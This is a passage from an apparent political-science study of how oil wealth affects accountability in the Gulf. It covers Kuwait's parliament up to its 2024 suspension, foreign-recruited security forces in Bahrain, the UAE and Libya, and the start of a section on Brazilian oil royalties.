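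Nosova, in a thesis on Kuwait's merchant elite, thinks this account portrays the merchants as too passive. Some families stayed active in parliamentary politics, sometimes in opposition to the government, and merchants as a group could still negotiate over how the state distributed its money. So the buyout was incomplete, although the merchants never again led a challenge like the one in 1938.

Herb traces a new kind of regime, which he calls dynastic monarchy, to the closing of the 1938 assembly. The ruler's relatives held few government posts before then and most of them afterwards, and other Gulf ruling families later copied this system. In his 1999 book *All in the Family*, Herb argued that it is unusually stable because senior relatives get important posts and potential rivals have a chance of inheriting the throne. He doubted that oil money was the main reason the Gulf monarchies had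 lasted, since the oil-rich monarchies of Iraq, Libya and Iran had all fallen.

### Why Kuwait had a strong parliament and its neighbors did not

Crystal's best-known work compares Kuwait with Qatar, where merchants were few and weak. She concluded that Kuwait's merchants had used their position before oil to gain a privileged one afterwards. In later work with Abdallah al-Shayeji, she suggested that the ruling family created a powerful parliament to counterbalance the merchants.

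Herb tested this explanation on other Gulf towns. He used the number of steamships that called at each port in the early 1900s as a rough measure of its merchants' trade.

| Town | Steamer visits | Legislative council in 1938 | Later national parliament's power to remove ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 34 | Merchants set one up, and the ruler closed it | Majority of elected members |
| Dubai | 50 | Merchants and dissident relatives of the ruler set one up, and the ruler closed it | None (United Arab Emirates) |
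| Manama | 65 | Britain prevented it | Two-thirds majority (Bahrain) |
| Doha | 0 | No movement | None (Qatar) |
| Abu Dhabi | 0 | No movement | None (United Arab Emirates) |

A strong merchant class predicts where people demanded a council in 1938, but not where a strong parliament later appeared. The timing also fits Crystal's explanation poorly, because the merchants suffered a serious defeat in 1939, and for the next two decades the ruling family could usually ignore demands for a parliament.

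Herb himself attributes Kuwait's parliament to the threat from Iraq. Kuwait became independent on June 19, 1961, and within a week the Iraqi prime minister claimed it as Iraqi territory. The Soviet Union kept Kuwait out of the United Nations. Kuwait could not defend itself, so it needed support from Britain and from Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was hostile to monarchies. In July the emir, Abdullah Salim, sent a delegation to the Arab capitals. In Cairo its merchant members spoke for the delegation and tried to convince Nasser that Kuwaitis supported the ruling family. The delegates reported that letting citizens take part in government would deprive Kuwait's enemies of an argument. In August the emir began to prepare elections for a constitutional convention, and by the end of 1962 Kuwait had a constitution.

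Qatar and the United Arab Emirates never had to prove that they were real countries in this way. Iran disputes three islands with the Emirates but does not claim the mainland. Bahrain is a partial parallel to Kuwait, since Iran claimed it until 1970. Bahrain's parliament opened in 1973, but the ruling family closed it in 1975.

The threat explains why the emir wanted a parliament, but not why he accepted a strong one. Four of the five men who drafted the constitution came from the merchant elite, and the fifth was the emir's son, Sheikh Saad. They gave a majority of the elected members the right to remove a minister. Sheikh Saad then tried to raise the requirement to two-thirds, or 34 votes instead of 26 in an assembly with 50 elected seats. A member of the committee appealed to the emir, who sided against his son. Herb infers that Abdullah Salim's liberal views mattered, but only once he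 was under pressure, because he had ruled since 1950 without serious reforms.

This seems to explain the parliament's origins better than Crystal's account does, although it relies on a few events in one small country. It also gives the merchants an important role, since they wrote most of the constitution. Herb thinks citizens' demands were probably necessary, but they had not been enough by themselves in Kuwait or anywhere else in the Gulf.

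### Questioning ministers

Under the 1962 constitution the emir appointed the ministers and could dissolve the National Assembly, but he had to hold a new election within two months. The deputies' strongest power was interpellation, a public questioning of a minister that could lead to a vote of no confidence. They never won such a vote, but several ministers resigned because they expected to lose. Deputies also had a role in approving the crown prince.

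The ruling family became less tolerant of parliament as the danger from Iraq receded. In 1967 the interior ministry stole the election in at least one district. In 1976 the emir closed parliament. (Al Jasser and Brown date this closure to 1978, but the emir they hold responsible had died by then.) When parliament reopened in 1981, the family hoped the new deputies would weaken its powers, but the deputies refused.

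The opposition won a majority for the first time in 1985. Deputies forced out one minister, called others for questioning and prepared to investigate a stock market crash in which the public suspected members of the ruling family of corruption. The emir suspended the Assembly in 1986. The dismissed deputies eventually led a protest movement against the closure. Despite the protests, the emir held elections in 1990 for a substitute council with few powers.

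Iraq invaded that August. The exiled ruling family met leading Kuwaitis, including opposition figures, in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and promised to restore the constitution in return for their support. The United States, which led the war to free Kuwait, also pressed the family to keep its promise. Kuwait's citizens had been unable to get the Assembly reopened in the four years before the invasion.

Both closures followed disputes over who would hold power or whom deputies could investigate. Changes in oil income do not explain them well, since the first came soon after oil prices had soared and the second came in the year prices collapsed.

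### Voters on the state payroll

Al Jasser and Brown report that about 80 percent of employed Kuwaiti citizens work in the public sector. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies, as they do in the other small, rich Gulf states. These foreign workers cannot vote, and they usually have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

Herb (2009) argues in *A Nation of Bureaucrats* that this division of labor shaped what the parliament did. If a law helped private firms grow, the profits would go to the firms' owners and most of the new jobs to foreigners. The government would collect little extra tax, and a Kuwaiti clerk or teacher would earn the same salary as before. Such voters had a much clearer interest in higher state pay. Deputies represented them faithfully, so many people saw the Assembly as an obstacle to private business. Over time the merchants, whose families had led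 the campaign for a parliament, turned against it.

Policy in the United Arab Emirates followed the interests of business owners, especially the ruling families, who profit when foreign workers and companies arrive. Citizens had little say and became a small minority, just above 10 percent of the population according to Herb (2016). *The Wages of Oil* (Herb 2015) presents Kuwait and the UAE as different possible futures for the smaller Gulf states. Kuwaitis got more political freedom and a less diversified economy. Herb also thinks the Emirati path makes a strong parliament ever less likely, because it would represent so few of the people who live and work there.

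In both countries, the people whose labor private companies need have no political rights, while most citizens receive salaries that oil pays for. A strike by Kuwaiti clerks would save the treasury money, but teachers, nurses and police officers could cause more trouble. After a rumor that the government would raise the retirement age and cut pensions, more than 2,300 teachers applied for early retirement, and the government's spokesman eventually denied the rumor. Public employees can therefore get a government's attention over their pay and pensions, but forcing it to hold an election would be much harder.

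### The suspension of 2024 and its aftermath

In its last years the Assembly was nearly always in conflict with the cabinet. Kuwait bans political parties, so deputies had no organized majority to agree on a program. They could block an unelected cabinet but had no responsibility for governing. Emirs responded by calling elections. Arab News' *Kuwait needs political stability to implement reforms* counts 12 dissolutions between 2006 and May 2024, about one every 18 months. TRT World's *Kuwait's Parliament dissolved again, new polls in coming months* reports that in March 2023 the Constitutional Court annulled the September 2022 election and reinstated the previous parliament, which the government soon dissolved again.

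In 2022, Crown Prince Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, who had spent his career in the security services, threatened unspecified "other measures" in a speech quoted in Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*. He became emir in December 2023. On May 10, 2024, weeks after an election, he dissolved the Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. "I will not let democracy be exploited to destroy the state," he said on television, as quoted in Belfer Center's *Kuwait's Suspended Parliament*. His decree affected seven articles, including the requirement to hold an election within two months and the article that forbids suspending the constitution.

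The emir then appointed a crown prince without parliament's approval. He also left most of his own relatives out of the cabinet, so the suspension strengthened him more than it did the ruling family. He had promised that a committee would propose constitutional changes within six months, but as of March 2025, when Al Jasser and Brown wrote, the government had ignored this promise.

By then the government had also taken citizenship from more than 40,000 people, or more than one in 40 of Kuwait's roughly 1.5 million citizens. It accused some of them of inventing family ties to obtain citizenship. Others were artists and other cultural figures who had received it as an honor, and women who had acquired it legally by marrying Kuwaitis. A court had classified nationality decisions as sovereign acts, which judges cannot review. The government had stripped some opponents of their citizenship in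 2014, but it had never done this to so many people or to whole categories at once. Al Jasser and Brown believe this would have been unthinkable with a working parliament.

In August 2026 the emir took the right to vote from all naturalized citizens. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported that until then they could vote once they had been citizens for 30 years, but could not stand for election. Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) identifies the measure as Decree-Law 79 of 2026, an amendment to the nationality law of 1959.

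The Court of Cassation, Kuwait's highest appeal court, ruled against a large group of former deputies and activists in early September. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Court Orders Imprisonment of Former MPs, Including Musallam Al-Barrak* (2026), the charges were contesting the emir's rights and authority and spreading malicious news harmful to the country. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) lists the individual sentences and traces several cases to social media posts, including some that criticized a compulsory fingerprint and face scan.

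| Former deputy | Prison sentence | Conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Musallam Al-Barrak | 3 years | Spreading malicious news |
| Salem Al-Namlan | 3 years | Broadcasting malicious news |
| Muhannad Al-Sayer | 3 years | Challenging the emir's rights and spreading malicious news |
| Saleh Al-Mulla | 2 years | Challenging the emir's rights |
| Badr Al-Dahoum | 1 year, with hard labor | Insulting Constitutional Court judges |

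Al-Barrak, who used to win more votes than any other Kuwaiti politician, was abroad, as was Al-Namlan. The court also overturned the acquittals of 15 other people, 12 of them former deputies, and convicted them without imposing a penalty. On September 8 another court upheld an eight-year sentence against the former deputy Mohammed Al-Mutairi.

### Deadlock and the lack of leverage

Many Kuwaitis had lost patience with parliament before the emir closed it. In early 2024 the research network Arab Barometer interviewed 1,210 Kuwaitis, and 66 percent agreed that the Assembly had slowed the government, according to a report carried by Nordot. The same report mentions a $6.5 billion port that was due to open in 2019 but remained unfinished. The opposition had been losing support for much longer. Herb (2013) observed this in *Kuwait's Endless Elections*, after the opposition had boycotted two elections.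 Al Jasser and Brown agree that frustration with deadlock made the suspension attractive even to many people who were proud of Kuwait's openness.

However, people can believe that a parliament slows the government down and still want to keep it. The rulers had also contributed to the deadlock. They changed the electoral rules, and members of the ruling family reputedly funded candidates they favored. Deadlock also cannot explain why the emir closed the assembly in 1986, when it had a clear majority and was using it.

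The other explanation is that citizens had no way to punish the emir for closing parliament. Most of his government's revenue came from oil and kept arriving after the decree. The Assembly had some power over money and had blocked the government from drawing on the state's wealth fund, but this power existed only in law, so it disappeared when the emir suspended the legislature. Taxpayers who control their own income can still withhold some of it after a ruler closes their parliament.

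The two explanations predict different things about the effect of a change in public opinion. If deadlock was the main problem, a government that performed no better than parliament should face pressure to restore it. Al Jasser and Brown found in 2025 that Kuwaitis were turning against the new arrangement because of the citizenship campaign, poor communication and a lack of development. A year and a half later, the emir had restricted the electorate and the courts had imprisoned more critics. This favors the explanation based on leverage, although fear of prosecution may now hide how much people object.

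Taxation would not necessarily have saved the Assembly. Tunisia's government depends mainly on taxes, but President Kais Saied suspended its deadlocked and unpopular parliament in 2021, and many Tunisians initially approved. An unpopular legislature is vulnerable however the state is funded. Lack of leverage probably explains why the emir could close Kuwait's parliament with few consequences for himself, while deadlock helps explain why he did so in 2024 and met so little resistance.

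Kuwait's rulers kept the Assembly for domestic reasons as well as to please foreign allies. Pressure from Iraq had greatly eased by 2003, when Saddam Hussein fell, and the Assembly lasted another 21 years. Herb attributes its survival partly to the politicians who owed their careers to elections and partly to Kuwaitis' pride in having more freedom than their neighbors. An emir who closed parliament therefore risked losing public approval. That risk protected the Assembly through many disputes with emirs who disliked it, but it did not stop one who accepted the risk and faced no objection from a foreign protector.

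### Whether parliament will return

Al Jasser and Brown write that the emir or his successor could restore the old system, reform it or abandon it. In March 2025 they thought parliament would probably return in some form, most likely under the next emir. Sheikh Mishal was then 84, and his crown prince had long experience of working with deputies. A new emir also has to choose a crown prince, and parliament's approval could help him settle the choice among rival relatives. Sheikh Mishal has excluded most of the ruling family from government, which has weakened the arrangement that Herb thinks keeps Gulf monarchies stable.

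Others based their optimism on Kuwait's past. Qantara's *Can semi-democracy survive?* predicted that parliament would return by May 2028, when the four years set by the decree end. Past restorations are a weak guide, though, because the one in 1991 followed an invasion and American pressure. The 2026 war with Iran severely damaged Kuwait's economy, but the emir has not reopened parliament to gain support. Iran does not claim Kuwait as its territory, so he has less need than his predecessors did to prove that Kuwaitis want to be a separate country.

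The decree on naturalized voters suggests that the government has not ruled out another election, since it would otherwise have little reason to decide who may vote. Gulf House had already described a scenario in which the emir amends the constitution, ends parliament's role in choosing the crown prince and limits the vote to people with founding citizenship. In that scenario Kuwaitis would elect a parliament again, but only after the government had removed many voters and the courts had removed many of the best-known candidates.

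## Foreign-recruited security forces in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates

Oil income frees a ruler from depending on most of his citizens' taxes and labor, but he still needs soldiers and police. Kuwait's emir closed parliament in 2024 with a televised speech, whereas Bahrain's king needed armed men to clear crowds off the streets in 2011, and his family's rule depended on whether they would obey. The shah of Iran relied on conscripts, many of whom eventually refused to shoot other Iranians. Several Gulf rulers recruit soldiers and police from abroad, who have no relatives in the crowd. If these recruits are reliable, a ruler with enough money may not need his own citizens for security either.

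### Why forces stay loyal

*The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (Bellin 2004) starts from Skocpol's observation that revolutions rarely topple governments, even though many people hate theirs. In Skocpol's view, the outcome depends on whether the state can still use force effectively. Bellin applies this to democratization, arguing that an autocracy survives demands for democracy if its army and police have both the capacity and the will to crush them. South Korea's government had the capacity to put down the protests of 1987 but chose not to. Benin's ruler wanted to suppress demands for democracy in 1989 but lacked the means.

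Bellin names four conditions that affect capacity and will. The first is money, since unpaid soldiers go home. Rent helps because a government that receives it directly can pay its forces before anyone else. In one year, Egypt cut subsidies on basic goods by 14 percent under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund and raised its military budget by 22 percent. Egypt's rent included about 2 billion dollars a year in American aid, so in her account a ruler does not need his own oil to pay his forces. The second condition is foreign support, which gives a government confidence as well as weapons.

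The third condition is how the forces choose and promote their officers. Officers promoted by rules and merit can expect to keep their careers under a new government, but it might dismiss or even kill those who owe their posts to family, sect or friendship with the ruler. Bellin therefore expects more professional forces to be less loyal in a crisis. The fourth condition is the size of the protests. Shooting thousands of people can split an army and drive away foreign allies, as Iran's generals feared in 1979.

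The fourth condition is partly circular, because people protest less where they expect the police to shoot. Bellin acknowledges this but points out that some repressive governments tolerate churches or student groups that can later organize mass protests.

The Arab uprisings gave Bellin's theory a fair test, because she had classified several armies seven years earlier. The Egyptian and Tunisian armies, which she had described as highly rule-governed, both let their presidents fall in 2011. She had described Syria's army as full of the ruler's relatives and fellow Alawites, and most of its officers fought for him. Bellin (2012) concluded that differences in the will to repress had decided which regimes lasted.

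### Guarding against the guards

A force strong enough to defeat a crowd is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, officers and others attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and half succeeded. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria then managed to stay in power for so long. He found five common practices:

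- Rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives or members of their own sect or tribe.
- They built a second army alongside the regular one.
- They set up several security agencies to watch the army and each other.
- They trained regular officers well in the technical side of their work.
- They found enough money to pay for all this.

The second army has to be near the capital, report to the ruler separately and be strong enough to stop a few disloyal units, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia, for example, moved its regular army to distant bases and placed its National Guard between the army and the capital.

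Training regular officers well can make a coup harder, even though it seems risky. A competent officer who sees a second army in the capital will want more units on his side before he attempts a coup. He then has to tell more people about the plan, and each of them might report him.

Researchers disagree about how well these methods work. Powell (2017) cites several studies in which coup-proofing reduced the likelihood of coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became less frequent but that rulers' total risk over their longer time in office remained high. Both findings can be true. For example, a ruler with a 10 percent risk of being overthrown in a coup each year has a 41 percent chance of being overthrown within five years. If he cuts the yearly risk to 2 percent and stays for 25 years, his total risk is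 still 40 percent.

Recruiting foreigners follows from the same reasoning as Quinlivan's five practices, though it is not one of them. Trusted relatives can fill only a few posts. The Saudi royal family, for example, made up about 0.2 percent of the country's population. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply the 10,000 ordinary soldiers of one division, even if every man aged 20 to 39 serves. A ruler whose own group is too small can trust other citizens or recruit foreigners.

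### Bahrain's shortage of trusted recruits

Bahrain's ruling Al Khalifa family is Sunni, while most citizens are Shia. Bellin reported that Bahrain had 33.8 men under arms per 1,000 people, about twice the regional average. About 62 percent of residents were citizens in the 2001 census, so this equals about 54 per 1,000 citizens. Quinlivan's method gives a rough estimate of how many men the Sunni community could supply. If Sunnis were 40 percent of citizens (the share is disputed) and 14 percent of them were men aged 20 to 39, as in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, the community had 56 such men per 1,000 citizens. Recruiting a force of Bahrain's size only from Sunni citizens would have taken almost every young man in that community.

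Bahrain's government could have recruited more Shia but largely kept them out. In a 2009 survey by the political scientist Justin Gengler, none of the employed Shia men reported working for the police or army. The government instead hired many Sunnis from Pakistan, Yemen, Jordan and Syria. In 2011 a foundation linked to the Pakistani army advertised for former soldiers and riot-control instructors to serve in Bahrain's National Guard. In July of that year, Al Jazeera cited sources in Islamabad who said Bahrain had recently hired at least 2,500 former Pakistani servicemen. If this is right, the new recruits outnumbered the existing National Guard, which had three brigades of about 400 men each.

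Members of the ruling Al Khalifa family headed the army, the interior ministry and the National Security Agency, according to the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry (2011), a panel of foreign jurists that the king appointed after the uprising. The three bodies also reported upward separately. This arrangement closely matches the one Quinlivan describes, except that Bahrain added foreigners to the lower ranks.

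### The uprising of 2011

Protests began on February 14, 2011, three days after Egypt's president resigned. Demonstrators camped at the Pearl Roundabout, a large traffic circle in the capital, Manama. On February 17 riot police cleared it by force, with help from the army. The Commission found that the killing of civilians brought many more people into the streets and led protesters to increase their demands. Some of the later demonstrations drew an estimated 100,000 people or more, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens.

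The government then pulled its forces back, and the crown prince began talks with the opposition. The talks failed. By mid-March, protesters had blocked major roads, and Sunni and Shia civilians were clashing. Mobs also attacked South Asian workers. The Commission reports that the mobs targeted Pakistanis in particular because some served, or were suspected of serving, in the police and army.

On March 14 troops from other Gulf monarchies entered Bahrain, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police according to news reports. The next day the king declared a state of emergency, which lasted until June 1. Security forces cleared the roundabout again, and the government bulldozed the site and, PBS reported, tore down the monument the roundabout was named after.

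The Commission counted 35 deaths linked to the uprising between February 14 and April 15.

| Who died | Whom the Commission held responsible | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Security forces | 19 |
| Civilians | Other civilians | 2 |
| Civilians | Could not establish | 9 |
| Police officers | Demonstrators | 3 |
| Police officer | Army | 1 |
| Army officer | Could not establish | 1 |

Its figures are not fully consistent, because it states elsewhere that mobs killed four foreign residents.

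The authorities arrested 2,929 people under the emergency decree and released 2,178 of them without charge. The army made 100 arrests, the National Guard 103 and the National Security Agency 179 on military warrants. If the total includes all of these, the interior ministry's police presumably made most of the other 2,500 or more arrests. The Commission received 559 complaints of mistreatment in custody, all but nine from Shia. It found that officers had beaten detainees, given them electric shocks and deprived them of sleep, and described this as a deliberate practice.

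Employers also dismissed 2,075 public-sector and 2,464 private-sector employees for joining or supporting strikes, although the Commission thought the strikes were probably legal. The government later reinstated most of the public-sector employees. But Bahrain had managed without several thousand workers for months, while the shah could not manage that long without his oil workers.

The troops from the other monarchies seem to have done little of the fighting, and the Commission found no evidence that they had violated human rights. Their arrival probably mattered more because it freed Bahrain's own forces from guard duty and assured the ruling family that its neighbors would not let it fall. The Commission also found no link between Iran and specific incidents, contrary to the government's claims, though it could not check secret intelligence.

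Bahrain's forces obeyed even though few countries have seen protests so large relative to their population. This fits Bellin's theory, since commanders from the ruling family would have lost everything in a revolution. It is harder to say how much the foreign recruits contributed. The Commission's main findings do not break down the shootings by the nationality of the men who fired. Many Bahraini Sunnis also served in the forces, and they had their own reasons to fear an opposition-led government. Foreign recruits made the forces larger, but Bahrain might have put down the uprising without them.

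The Commission recommended that the security forces recruit from all of Bahrain's communities. A decade later, the Bahrain Center for Human Rights, a campaign group, reviewed the official response in *Cosmetic Reforms* (2023) and judged the changes superficial.

### Granting and removing citizenship

Bahrain has given citizenship to some of its foreign recruits. Opposition groups believe the government does this partly to raise the Sunni share of the population. Nobody outside the government knows how many recruits have become citizens, because it does not publish a full account. Citizenship makes recruits harder to send home. It also gives them a better reason to stay loyal than wages alone, since they can bring up their families in Bahrain but might lose that right under a new government.

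The government has meanwhile taken citizenship away from its critics. The 2011 emergency decree allowed it to withdraw the citizenship of anyone it considered a danger to public order. From 2012 to 2019 it revoked the citizenship of at least 990 people, according to a Bahrain Institute for Rights and Democracy count cited in News Ghana's *Bahrain Strips 69 of Citizenship Over Iran Sympathy After Gulf War*. The king restored citizenship to 551 people in 2019, and the mass revocations stopped for seven years.

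Bahrain resumed revoking citizenship after Iran attacked it and other Gulf states in the war that began in February 2026. On April 27 the government revoked the citizenship of 69 people, all of them "of non-Bahraini origin", according to the interior ministry (Khaleej Times, *Bahrain revokes citizenship of 69 for glorifying Iranian attacks, spying*, 2026). The opposition group Al-Wefaq objected that the authorities had neither detained nor tried them (Shafaq News, *Bahrain strips 69 of citizenship in ‘collective punishment’, opposition says*, 2026).

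All 69 people stripped of citizenship were Shia of Iranian descent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026). Thirty-three were children, the youngest 19 days old, and at least 46 people became stateless. One family had documents showing it had held Bahraini nationality for over a century. Up to 14 percent of Bahrain's population has Iranian ancestry, so the decision was also a warning to many others.

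Al-Monitor's *Stateless and forced into exile, Bahraini families stuck in limbo* (2026) describes a man whom the authorities forced to leave for Iran with his wife and three-month-old daughter. Human Rights Watch found that attempts to deport people to Iran had failed. The government sent others to Turkey, which returned them, and later sent some to Oman.

Bahrain's government treats citizenship as something to exchange for loyalty. It may grant citizenship to a police recruit born in Pakistan, but it can also take citizenship away from a man whose great-grandfather was born in Bahrain because of his supposed foreign origin.

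### An ally's money

Bahrain has much less oil than its neighbors. Its onshore field produces fewer than 50,000 barrels a day. Most of its oil income comes from Abu Safah, an offshore field that it shares with Saudi Arabia. The Saudi state oil company runs the field and gives Bahrain half of the output, or about 150,000 barrels a day.

On March 10, 2011, four days before the Gulf troops arrived, the richer monarchies promised Bahrain 10 billion dollars over ten years for housing and public works. In 2018, as investors were losing confidence that Bahrain could pay its debts, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait promised another 10 billion. This money allowed the government to spend more of its own income on police, though most of it did not pay for them directly.

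An ally's money frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers, much as oil does, but he has to consider what the ally wants. Saudi rulers wanted to keep the Al Khalifas in power because Bahrain is a short drive across a causeway from Saudi Arabia's Shia population. They might not have paid for a settlement that gave the opposition real power.

*Authoritarian State Building in the Middle East*, which compares six countries including Bahrain and Kuwait, argues that foreign patrons shaped how rulers dealt with opponents in the early years of their states, with lasting effects. The two monarchies are good examples. In 1961, Kuwait's emir needed to convince Arab governments that he had popular support, so he created a parliament. In 2011, Bahrain's neighbors were ready to help its king whether or not he compromised.

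### The Emirates' Colombian battalion

In May 2011 Mazzetti and Hager's New York Times article, *Secret Desert Force Set Up by Blackwater's Founder*, reported that the United Arab Emirates was secretly building a battalion of 800 foreign soldiers. It described a $529 million contract with a company that Erik Prince, the founder of the American security firm Blackwater, had set up in Abu Dhabi. Many of the recruits were Colombian veterans, who entered the country as construction workers and trained under American, European and South African instructors.

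According to documents the reporters obtained, the battalion was to carry out special operations at home and abroad, protect oil pipelines and skyscrapers from terrorists, and put down internal revolts. The dangers its planners had in mind included unrest in the camps that house foreign laborers. Emiratis are a small minority of the country's residents, so most of the people the soldiers might face would also be foreigners. Prince reportedly did not want Muslim recruits because he doubted they would kill other Muslims.

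The Colombians earned about 150 dollars a day, several times what they could earn at home. At that rate, wages for all 800 would have cost about 44 million dollars a year. The contract would have covered these wages for about 12 years, so much of the money must have gone to instructors, equipment and the company itself. The Emirates could easily afford the contract, but competent men were harder to find. Some recruits had barely used a weapon, and the training fell behind schedule.

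There is no public evidence that the Emirates ever used the battalion against protesters at home. The country later used foreign soldiers mostly abroad. In November 2015 Hager and Mazzetti reported that the Emirates had sent about 450 Latin American soldiers to Yemen, where it was fighting the Houthis alongside Saudi Arabia. Since 2024 Colombian veterans have also fought in Sudan's civil war for the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Colombian journalists traced their recruitment to a security company in the Emirates, whose government denies supporting the group. Colombia's president then called for a ban on recruiting mercenaries. If other governments take similar steps, foreign soldiers could become harder to hire.

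Foreigners have also held senior posts. Mike Hindmarsh, a retired Australian general, commanded the Emirates' elite Presidential Guard for years. A foreign commander poses little threat to the rulers because he has no tribe or family in the country to support a bid for power. The Emirates has also lent its own forces to an ally again. Khaleej Times reported that they were in Bahrain during the 2026 war and that an Iranian missile killed a Moroccan contractor working for them there.

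### Why Gulf rulers began to draft citizens

Three of the richest oil states called on more of their citizens to serve in uniform in the 2010s, which suggests that oil money could not replace them.

| Country | Law | Men liable | Length of service at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 2014 | Aged 18 to 35 | 3 or 4 months, depending on education |
| United Arab Emirates | 2014 | Aged 18 to 30 | 9 months, or 2 years without a secondary diploma |
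| Kuwait | 2015, in effect from 2017 | Aged 18 to 35 | 12 months |

Kuwait had suspended an earlier military draft in 2001, while Qatar and the Emirates had never had one. Both later lengthened their terms of service, to about a year in Qatar and 16 months in the Emirates.

Zoltan Barany's *Why Have Three Gulf States Introduced the Draft?* (2017) considers both military and social motives. On the military side, Gulf rulers were increasingly concerned about Iran and less sure that the United States would defend them, and the jihadist group Islamic State had seized large parts of Iraq. Their states also have very few citizens. Qatar has perhaps 300,000, of whom only about 42,000 would be men aged 20 to 39 by Quinlivan's method.

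Jon Alterman and Margo Balboni put more weight on social motives in *Citizens in Training*, a study of the Emirates. They see the draft as a way to give young men discipline, better health and a stronger national identity before oil income declines. A government that expects to need productive citizens later has reason to train them now, even if it does not need their labor yet.

The length of service helps distinguish these motives. Qatar's first draft lasted three months, which is too short to train a useful soldier, so its purpose must have been mainly social. The Emirates extended its term of service while fighting in Yemen, where one missile strike in September 2015 killed at least 45 of its soldiers. The timing suggests a real military need. The Emirates may also have wanted citizens to share in the sacrifice, because a war fought only by foreigners does little to unite a country.

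These rulers can draft citizens to defend the country and still hire foreigners for tasks that citizens might refuse. Arming citizens is also less risky for them than it was for the shah, because most of their citizens have good state jobs and benefits to protect. Bahrain has not introduced a draft, perhaps because it would give military training to the Shia majority. But Saudi Arabia and Oman have not introduced one either, so Bahrain's lack of a draft is weak evidence for this explanation.

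In European history, rulers who needed mass armies often gave ordinary men the vote. Nothing similar has happened in the Gulf so far. Qatar elected most of a legislative council for the first time in 2021, but abolished the elections by referendum three years later. Kuwait was already drafting its citizens when the emir suspended their parliament. Conscripts who serve briefly in peacetime have little to bargain with, and a government that can hire replacements could probably resist their demands even in wartime.

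### Libya's foreign fighters

Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya from 1969 until he fell in 2011, despite having oil money, foreign fighters and relatives in command. He kept the regular army weak because he feared a coup. The best-equipped units were separate brigades, including one under his son Khamis. For decades he also recruited men from Chad, Niger, Mali and Sudan, some of whom settled in Libya.

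When the uprising began in February, many soldiers in the eastern city of Benghazi joined it or went home, and Gaddafi lost the east within days. Powell suggests that a coup-proofed ruler may be vulnerable to this kind of rebellion because fear of a coup makes him reluctant to send his loyal units away from the capital. Benghazi is about 1,000 kilometers by road from Tripoli, so rebels there had time to organize before Gaddafi's loyal units reached them.

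Rumors exaggerated the number of foreign fighters. Rebels often accused Black Africans of being mercenaries, but human rights investigators found that many of the people the rebels had seized were migrant workers. Some foreigners certainly fought for Gaddafi, but nobody has a reliable count, so it is hard to know whether they fought better or worse than his Libyan troops.

In March, forces loyal to Gaddafi were approaching Benghazi when France, Britain and the United States began bombing them. NATO soon took over the campaign. Foreign governments froze Libyan state assets, including more than 30 billion dollars in the United States, and oil exports nearly stopped. Tripoli fell in August, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

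Bellin's conditions help to explain why Bahrain's forces held and Gaddafi's did not.

| | Bahrain, 2011 | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Allies promised more | Oil exports stopped, and other governments froze assets |
| Foreign powers | Sent troops to help the ruler | Bombed the ruler's forces |
| Commanders | Ruling family headed the army and police | Gaddafi's sons led some units, but many others defected |
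| Opposition | Large crowds, mostly unarmed | Armed rebels who held territory |

The foreign intervention was probably decisive, and Gaddafi might well have retaken Benghazi without it. His defeat therefore does not prove that hired fighters are useless, but it does show that they can do little for a ruler who has lost his money and allies. Many of the Malian fighters went home with their weapons, and some joined a rebellion there in early 2012.

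### What a ruler still has to supply

A ruler who has too few citizens, or does not trust them, can recruit foreigners to guard buildings, patrol streets and fight in wars that citizens would not accept. A state as rich as the Emirates can easily pay these recruits from oil income, and allies can cover the expense for a state like Bahrain. If the money stops, a foreigner may leave sooner than a citizen, because he has a home elsewhere and often no other reason to stay.

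Reliable commanders are harder to hire than soldiers, and even a ruler's relatives can be dangerous. After Syria's president Hafez al-Asad fell ill in 1983, he came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who had four brigades in Damascus assigned to protect the regime, wanted to take over. In February 1984 units loyal to the president took up positions in the city, and the two sides faced each other for weeks before Rifaat backed down. Quinlivan, who describes the standoff, notes that religious leaders had reportedly told some of Rifaat's Alawite soldiers to leave his brigades. Foreign soldiers would have had no such leaders to listen to, but they would also have had less reason to care which brother won.

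Whether security forces will fire on a crowd depends on whether they can safely quit or change sides, as well as on whether they have relatives in it. Iraq's security services under Saddam Hussein had committed so many crimes that their members could expect no mercy if he fell. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. Men in that position fight to the end because they cannot change sides. A naturalized policeman with children in Bahrain is closer to their position than a Colombian on a contract, who can resign.

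Oil income therefore changes whom a ruler depends on. He can do without conscripts from a hostile population, but as long as people rather than machines carry his weapons, he needs a group that will obey him even when that is dangerous. This group can be small and made up of foreigners, who can ask for higher pay or citizenship but have no reason to ask for a parliament.

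## Taxes, royalties and accountability in Brazil's towns and in field experiments

Countries such as Bahrain and Libya differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of oil easily. Towns in one country share a constitution, national courts and an electoral system, so comparing them is more informative if some receive oil money by luck. Brazil's rules for sharing offshore oil royalties unintentionally came close to creating this experiment. Elsewhere, researchers have randomized tax collection, or what people are told about where public money comes from.

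### How Brazil divides its offshore royalties

Oil companies in Brazil pay up to 10 percent of the value of their output in royalties. Municipalities, governed by elected mayors and councils, receive about 30 percent of this, or roughly 3 percent of the value of the oil. The largest share of the municipal money goes to towns that "face" an oilfield. The national statistics office drew lines out to sea from the coast, some at right angles to it and some parallel, and a town gets credit for the part of a field that lies within its lines.

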